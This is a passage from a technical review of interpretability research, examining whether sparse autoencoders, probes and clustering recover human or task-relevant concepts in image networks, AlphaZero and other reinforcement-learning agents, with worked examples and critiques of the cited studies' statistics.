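CLIP's small lead over the DINO networks in how well the descriptions fit is also doubtful, because CLIP itself scored them. When BLIP, another model trained on pictures and text, scored the same descriptions, CLIP's score fell to 0.316, below DINOv2's 0.372 and DINOv3's 0.370.

The label tests don't show a consistent advantage for training on captions either. In Klotz and colleagues' study, DINOv2's best match to the bird attributes was slightly higher than CLIP's for two types of SAE and lower for the other two. The networks performed similarly on scenes, even though the CLIP model was large and the DINOv2 model was small. In Chiaburu and colleagues' study, SigLIP's average automated score was higher than DINOv2's with standard SAEs (0.32 against 0.28) but lower with SAEs that select latents one at a time (0.29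 against 0.39).

This seems to conflict with Takahashi and colleagues' results, in which some CLIP networks matched people's arrangement of objects far better than self-supervised networks did. But that study tested how a network arranges whole objects, whereas a single latent may respond to stripes, an eye or a patch of water. A network can learn to detect stripes from pictures alone, and people will recognise them. Captions are more likely to help with relationships that aren't visible, such as the one between crowns and thrones. To test this properly, researchers would have to train otherwise similar networks on the same pictures, with and without captions, and compare both their latents and their arrangement of objects.

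### Concepts spread over several latents

Some concepts, such as colour, vary continuously, so they may not correspond to any single latent. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that the language model Llama 3.1 8B represents ages, temperatures, days of the week and colours along smooth curves or surfaces, called manifolds. Gradually moving a representation from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's predictions gradually, which suggests the model uses this structure.

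An SAE can represent a manifold in two ways. It can use the same small set of latents S for every point x on it, so that

‖x − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖ ≤ ε, summing over the latents i in S

where ε is a small permitted error. Or it can tile the manifold, with different latents for different stretches. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs often do a mixture of both, in which many overlapping latents are active at once. In synthetic data with known manifolds, SAEs captured them best when about four latents were active at a time, and worse with fewer or more.

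Either way, a latent can be hard to name. Suppose a network arranges hues around a circle, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. An SAE can represent every hue with three latents pointing in those directions. Yellow, at 60°, is the sum of the red and green directions. But the latent that points towards red is most active at 30° and 330°, where its strength is 1.15, compared with 1 for red. A viewer shown the pictures that activate it most would see mostly orange and pink, and might not think of red.

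Klotz and colleagues' matching would also score this SAE badly on yellow, although the SAE represents hue perfectly. The matching treats a group of latents as active when any one of them is, but yellow requires the red and green latents to be active together. If the SAE instead had twelve latents, each covering 30° of hue, viewers could name most of them easily, but they couldn't tell from one latent that it belongs to a continuous scale or that the SAE could have divided the scale elsewhere.

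Bhalla and colleagues suggest looking for groups of latents that tend to be active together or to exclude each other, since these may belong to the same manifold. Their examples here come from a language model and synthetic data, so it is still unclear how often SAEs divide up colours or poses this way in image networks.

Rocchi and colleagues offer a way to compare labelled concepts with combinations of latents. Their labelled concepts come from *concept bottleneck models*, which predict human-chosen attributes from a picture and then use only those attributes to predict its category. Each attribute has a direction in the network's representation. The SAE's directions form a *cone*, the set of everything they can produce when added together in non-negative amounts:

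C = {Σ αⱼdⱼ : αⱼ ≥ 0}

If a labelled direction lies inside the cone, some combination of latents can reproduce it. Yellow would pass this test because it is the sum of red and green. Rocchi and colleagues treat the labelled concepts as only a partial list of what the SAE should find, so it isn't penalized for also having latents for water or branches.

If the cone is too wide, lying inside it means little. The three hue directions can produce any direction in their plane, including ones that match nothing a person would recognise. Rocchi and colleagues therefore also ask whether a few latents are enough to reproduce each labelled concept. They report that SAEs recover these concepts best at intermediate sparsity.

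The labelled directions are also uncertain, since Ramaswamy and colleagues got very different directions for the same concept from two collections of photographs. An SAE could therefore match one direction for "ceiling" and miss the other.

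## Chess concepts in AlphaZero and state groupings in other agents

Photographs, captions and text come from people, so a network trained on this material could pick up human concepts from it. Some game-playing agents learn without it. An agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a chess game. In reinforcement learning, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Rewards also let researchers define exactly when two inputs are alike for a task.

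### When two states are equivalent

A state is the situation an agent faces, such as a position on a chessboard. Two states are equivalent under bisimulation if every action has the same consequences in both. The bisimulation distance measures how far states s and t fall short of this:

d(s, t) = maxₐ [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ d(s′, t′) ]

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ and t′ are the states that the action leads to from s and t. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula uses whichever action makes the two states differ most. If an action can have several outcomes, d(s′, t′) becomes the average distance between the outcomes when we pair them up as closely as possible.

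Suppose an agent stands in a room with one door. It can leave, which ends the game, or open the door and collect whatever is in the next room, which ends the game one step later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a treasure worth 10 behind the door is worth 9 now.

| Room | Appearance | Behind the door | Reward for leaving | Best action | Value | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 10 | 1 | Open | 9 | 0 |
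| B | Red, with a small crack in the door | 0 | 1 | Leave | 1 | 9 |
| C | Blue | 10 | 1 | Open | 9 | 0 |
| D | Green | 5 | 1 | Open | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| E | Yellow | 0 | 9 | Leave | 9 | 9 |

A and B look almost identical. Leaving has the same result in both, but opening the door leads to rooms that differ by 10, so the distance is 0.9 × 10 = 9. A and C look quite different, but each action has the same result in both, so their distance is 0. An algorithm that clustered pictures of the rooms would probably put A with B, while bisimulation puts A with C.

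Looser definitions of "task-relevant" give other groups. If we group rooms by the best action, D joins A and C. If we group them by value, meaning the most reward the agent can expect, E joins A and C, although the agent should open the door in A and leave in E. All these groupings depend on the reward. If the agent earned a bonus for finding blue walls, A and C would no longer be equivalent.

Very few pairs of chess positions are strictly equivalent, because every legal move in one would need a counterpart in the other. Studies of chess networks instead look for directions in the representation that track something useful, such as king safety.

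### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. Given a position, its network outputs a probability for each move and a prediction of the result, and a search program uses both to look ahead. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether the network represents the concepts that human chess players use.

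They needed concepts that a computer could calculate for any position. Some came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for material (the total worth of the pieces), king safety, mobility and so on. The researchers programmed another 116, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They then took positions from 100,000 human games and recorded the network's representation of each, which has 16,384 numbers per layer. For every concept and layer, they fitted a probe by minimising

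(1/N) Σₙ (w · zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

Here zₙ is the representation of position n, cₙ is the concept's value there, and w and b are the probe's weights. The second term pushes most of the weights to zero. For yes-or-no concepts, they used a version that predicts a probability. They scored the probes on 30,000 other positions.

Probes given the trained network's representations predicted many human concepts well, though not perfectly. They generally did much worse when given the raw board or an untrained network's representations, and they scored zero on random labels. Training must therefore have made the information easier to read. For many concepts, accuracy rose sharply after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Across the network's 20 layers, it levelled off about halfway through.

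McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from human concepts. When they used only the number of each kind of piece, the best-fitting piece values were close to the conventional ones after 128,000 training steps. Material was important early in training, and king safety and mobility became important later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, studied games between versions of AlphaZero and described a similar order before he had seen the other results.

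AlphaZero can't have copied these concepts from human games. More likely, it shares them with people because both were trying to solve the same problem, and anyone who wants to win must notice when their queen is in danger. Because these human concepts are also useful for the task, finding them doesn't show that a network would learn human concepts that don't help it win.

Some results suggest that AlphaZero keeps only the useful concepts. Stockfish's score for imbalances between the two sides' pieces could be predicted from AlphaZero's early layers but not from its last shared layer, and the score contributed almost nothing to AlphaZero's evaluation. Stockfish's score for threats became easier to predict during training and then harder again as AlphaZero grew stronger.

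The task doesn't fully determine what AlphaZero learns, however. Many players consider two replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, equally good. In two of four training runs that began from different random weights, AlphaZero gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and in the other two it strongly preferred the alternative. If chance can determine which of two good moves AlphaZero prefers, it might also influence some of the concepts AlphaZero learns.

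### What the unlabelled analysis found

Probes can only find concepts on the researchers' list, and they don't show whether the network groups positions by those concepts. For example, a probe could read both colour and shape from the coordinates of the four objects in the first section, although k-means grouped them only by colour.

McGrath and colleagues therefore also used non-negative matrix factorization, a form of dictionary learning that allows no negative numbers. People can then look at positions where a learned direction, called a factor, is strong and try to work out what it represents.

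The researchers could interpret several factors, and the 2021 version of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* describes some as relating to the choice of move. But the 2022 version acknowledges that most factors in later layers remain unexplained. The strong evidence for human concepts in AlphaZero therefore comes from the labelled probes, while the method closest to concept discovery produced mostly factors that nobody could name.

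AlphaZero's later layers could contain concepts that people lack. The labelled probes are consistent with this, since their accuracy usually stopped rising well before the last layers. But a factor could also be hard to name because the factorization mixed several familiar concepts or split one into pieces.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern in another chess network, a grandmaster-level model with 270 million parameters. They detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as alien. The deeper layers may also have discarded information that the network no longer needed to choose a move.

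### Searching for concepts that people lack

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, and to teach them to grandmasters. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), defines a concept as a concise unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task. This definition doesn't require any person to have the concept already.

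The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions came from late in training and differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, so their different choices were likely to involve advanced ideas. For each position, the researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero's search rated highest and some lower-rated lines.

They then looked for a direction v in the network's representation that separated the preferred line from an inferior one at every step t:

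minimise Σᵢ |vᵢ| subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every t

Here zₜ⁺ is the representation after t moves of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ is the same for the inferior line. Inferior lines that branched off later provided further constraints. For plans meant to prevent something, the inequality was reversed.

Taken literally, the formula has a useless solution, because setting every entry of v to zero meets all the constraints. The researchers presumably also required a minimum gap between the scores of the two lines. Suppose the gap must be at least 1, a preferred position is (3, 1), and an inferior one is (1, 2). The smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0), which scores the positions 1.5 and 0.5 and ignores the second coordinate.

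Nobody labelled the positions, but AlphaZero's preferences determined which lines v had to separate, so the resulting concepts are task-relevant by construction. Running k-means on the same representations would not guarantee task relevance.

### Teachability and novelty

A direction with thousands of coordinates can easily satisfy the few constraints from one position by chance. Schut and colleagues looked for directions that applied more widely by finding other positions where the same direction separated the preferred line from an inferior one. They called these positions prototypes and used them to test whether another network could learn the concept.

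The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The researchers trained it to imitate the final version on some prototypes and tested it on the rest. They compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

For the concepts shown in the journal version, students trained on prototypes improved much more on new prototypes than students trained on random positions did. The prototype-trained students also improved more on random positions. The prototypes may therefore have been better teaching material in general, and some of the improvement on new prototypes may not have come from learning the specific concept.

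The next filter tested whether a concept was new to people. The researchers collected the network's representations of positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and found the main directions in each set. They then approximated v using the first k directions from each and compared the errors:

novelty = ‖v − v_human‖² − ‖v − v_AZ‖²

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), the main direction in human games is (1, 0) and the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0, 1). Reconstructing v from the human direction leaves an error of 0.8² = 0.64, and reconstructing it from AlphaZero's leaves 0.6² = 0.36. The novelty is the difference, 0.28. The researchers kept a concept only if its novelty was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter.

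As the example shows, a concept can pass this filter even if human games capture a good part of it. The filter also compares only positions that arise in games. Grandmasters might understand an idea but rarely get to use it, or avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent.

### The study with four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each player tried to solve puzzles from three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles from the same concepts. Each of these three phases had four puzzles per concept, and each player got different concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

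| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. The fourth player's result is uncertain because the article reports a gain of 6 percentage points, which would fit 7 out of 16. Either way, that player solved only one more puzzle than before.

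Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That is too small, because the standard error would be at least about 0.3 even if the gains and losses were as evenly spread as the counts allow. The average gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors, not seven. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time.

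The journal version describes no control group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players might have improved because the second phase taught them to expect unusual moves, but they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this. A good control would be to show other grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to random difficult positions and then give them the same final test. The experiments with student networks included a comparison of this kind.

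One puzzle illustrates the kind of idea the players had to learn. The grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, in line with ordinary principles. AlphaZero first moved it to g5 to provoke a pawn move that weakens Black's king, then retreated to e3. In the main line, White later gives up the queen and still gets the better position, but would be losing without Black's earlier pawn move.

In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The grandmaster called the sacrifice "not natural". The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles in the first phase and two of four in the last.

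### Learnable, but not already human

The low scores in the first phase are evidence that the players weren't already using these ideas, at least not where AlphaZero would. The improvement suggests that they could learn to use them. But learning a grouping doesn't show that people would have made it themselves, and the same is true of the image clusters that people learned to recognise from examples.

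The study also doesn't show that the players learned AlphaZero's grouping. They never saw labels showing which puzzles belonged together, and they could have improved by learning several separate tricks or by giving less weight to material. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't immediately clear what their two example puzzles have in common. They could have tested whether the players learned the grouping by asking them to sort a mix of puzzles from several concepts.

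We also can't infer from these concepts what a typical concept in AlphaZero is like. Of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability filter and 17 would pass both filters. The candidates came only from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The researchers selected concepts for being unlike human play, so the fact that grandmasters found them unfamiliar is not evidence that AlphaZero's other concepts would be unfamiliar too.

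For the same reason, a 73% pass rate on the novelty filter does not show that 73% of AlphaZero's useful concepts are new to people. McGrath and colleagues' probes have the opposite bias, since they tested only for concepts that people had already defined. The matrix factorization comes closer to an unselected sample, but most of its later factors have no explanation. Researchers could get a better estimate by drawing directions at random before applying either filter and asking strong players whether they recognise a common idea in the matching positions.

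### Codes that follow pictures

Some agents group parts of what they see as they learn. IRIS learns a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action. It describes each image with codes from a fixed list called a codebook. Its encoder turns the image into several vectors and replaces each with the nearest code, as k-means assigns each item to the nearest mean. Because each code stands for many inputs, researchers have hoped that codes would correspond to recognisable things, such as water or trees.

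Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024), in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, tested this in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. They trained an IRIS agent with 512 codes and recorded 127,434 steps of its play. For each code in use, they made a heat map of the image regions that most influenced it. About 90% of the maps were blank, which left 205,231 covering 477 codes.

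The researchers cut out the highlighted regions and ran them through a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. If a code stands for one kind of thing, its cutouts should have similar representations, so they measured the average cosine similarity between each cutout and the mean for its code. Most codes scored barely higher than random sets of cutouts. Only a handful were clearly consistent, including codes for stone, grass, water and the numbers in the agent's inventory, and even some of these had exceptions.

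Eaton and colleagues suggest that the training objective explains the result. The codes only have to reconstruct the image together, so no single code needs to represent an object. Each vector also contains information from the entire image, so a code can depend on things outside the highlighted region. If so, the codes would be products of image compression and wouldn't individually match what people see.

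The test measured only visual similarity. A code for "things worth collecting" might include wood, stone and water, which look different but could matter to the agent in similar ways. That code would score badly even if it were an excellent task-relevant abstraction. Testing for task relevance would require comparing the values or best actions of the states in which each code appears. The ImageNet network may also be a poor measure of similarity between small game graphics, since it was trained on photographs.

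### Clusters that determine moves

PRISM, introduced in *Prism* (Pravetz, 2026), tests groupings of states by actions rather than appearance. It sorts a trained agent's representations into 64 clusters with k-means, then trains a new policy (a rule for choosing actions) that sees only the current cluster's number. The main experiments used Go on a 7×7 board.

Pravetz took 500 positions and replaced each one's cluster number with five others in turn. The policy's move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 cases. The reported p-value is extremely small, but it is consistent with a test against a 50% change rate. That is the wrong baseline, because a policy that didn't use the cluster number would never change its move.

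The larger problem is that the new policy's choice depends only on the cluster number and the rules about legal moves, so the 69.4% mainly shows how often two clusters call for different moves. It doesn't show that the original agent used these clusters. To test that, Pravetz would have to change the original agent's representation from one cluster's region to another's and see whether its move changed as predicted.

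Pravetz also replaced the policy's moves with random ones whenever the position belonged to a particular cluster. Doing this for the most common cluster, which covered 33.0% of positions, lowered the win rate from 100% to 90.6%. Doing it for another cluster, which covered only 15.4%, lowered the win rate to 51.8%. A cluster's frequency is a poor guide to its importance for winning, so a method that finds concepts by their frequency could give the less important cluster more prominence.

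However, a high win rate is weak evidence that the clusters capture strategy, because a policy can evidently do well in this setting without telling positions apart. For a second agent, which had learned by imitating the Go program GnuGo, every position in actual play fell into the same cluster. The policy trained on that single cluster had no information about the board, but it still beat GnuGo 98% of the time.

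The same problem affects Pravetz's attempt to transfer a policy from one agent to another. He matched the two agents' clusters one to one and reused the first agent's policy with the second agent's clusters. The two successful pairs had win rates of 69.5% and 76.4%. These results are weak evidence that the agents had similar concepts, because the matched clusters had an average similarity close to zero and, in one of these pairs, win rates under random matchings ranged from 0% to 96%.

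The clusters also depended on the random start of k-means. Between runs on the same data, the adjusted Rand index was only 0.214, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. This low score means that different runs often group different positions together. Pravetz argues that the underlying structure is stable and that mainly the cluster numbers change, citing a higher score on another measure (0.587), but renumbering clusters does not affect the adjusted Rand index.

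PRISM failed completely on Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. One agent's score fell from 15.1 points per life to 0.3, the same as random play. Pravetz explains that k-means grouped similar frames even when they required opposite actions, because the right move depends on the ball's direction.

The original agent played well, so it must have had some information about the ball's movement. That information was probably in the representation, but if so, it affected the distances too little to change the clusters. The frames are like rooms A and B, which look almost the same but require different actions. Clustering an agent's representations therefore doesn't guarantee task-relevant groups, even when the agent learned only from rewards.

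### Selecting concepts by their consequences

If the distances in a representation don't reflect what matters for the task, researchers can use the consequences of actions instead. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, do this to choose from a list of concepts that people or language models have already written down, such as whether the paddle is to the right of the centre. They measure how different two states are by

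D(s, t) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(t, a)|

Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Suppose opening the door is worth 9 in room A and 0 in room B, and leaving is worth 1 in both. Then D is 9. Unlike bisimulation, this distance doesn't depend on how the total builds up. A door that gave a reward of 9 immediately would be equivalent to one that led to a reward of 10 a step later.

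Their algorithm picks a limited number of concepts so that the states these concepts fail to distinguish are as close as possible by this measure. It can also require the concepts to separate a minimum share of the pairs of states that call for different actions. Later consequences count too. In a game with a locked door, for instance, knowing where the door is helps only if the agent can first get the key.

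A small example from Raman and colleagues has four states in a ring. At each step the agent can stay or move either way, and it earns 1 for each step it spends in state 1 or 3 and nothing in state 2 or 4. One concept is whether the state's number is even, and the other is whether it is divisible by three. An agent that uses only the evenness concept can stay in odd states and move out of even ones, for an average total of 9.5, the best possible. An agent that uses only divisibility by three can't tell state 1 from states 2 and 4. To reach state 3 it has to move whenever it is in any of those states, so it leaves a rewarded state whenever it starts in state 1, and it averages 9.1.

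Both concepts are easy for people to understand, but the rewards, not the numbers themselves, determine which is useful. If state 3 gave a reward of 1 and states 1, 2 and 4 gave none, divisibility by three would become the more useful concept.

Raman and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward an agent can lose by relying on the selected concepts:

loss ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest D between any two states that the concepts fail to distinguish. The limit is very loose. In the ring, the reported totals fit a discount of 0.9. States 1 and 2 then differ by 1.9, because staying is worth 10 in one and 8.1 in the other. With the poorer concept, the formula therefore allows a loss of up to 380, although the agent can never earn more than 10 and actually loses at most 0.9. In practice, the evidence for the method has to come from experiments. Raman and colleagues report that it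 recovered sets of concepts that people had chosen by hand and performed at least as well, in both standard test environments and healthcare ones.

That result suggests that some human concepts are good task-relevant abstractions, but not that an agent would discover them on its own, because every concept on the list was already understandable to people. Researchers could use the distance D to help with that question too, by comparing the average D between states that share a PRISM cluster or an IRIS code with the average for groups based on raw pixels. They could also ask people to sort the same states, and check whether the agent's groups match the human sorting more closely than they match D.
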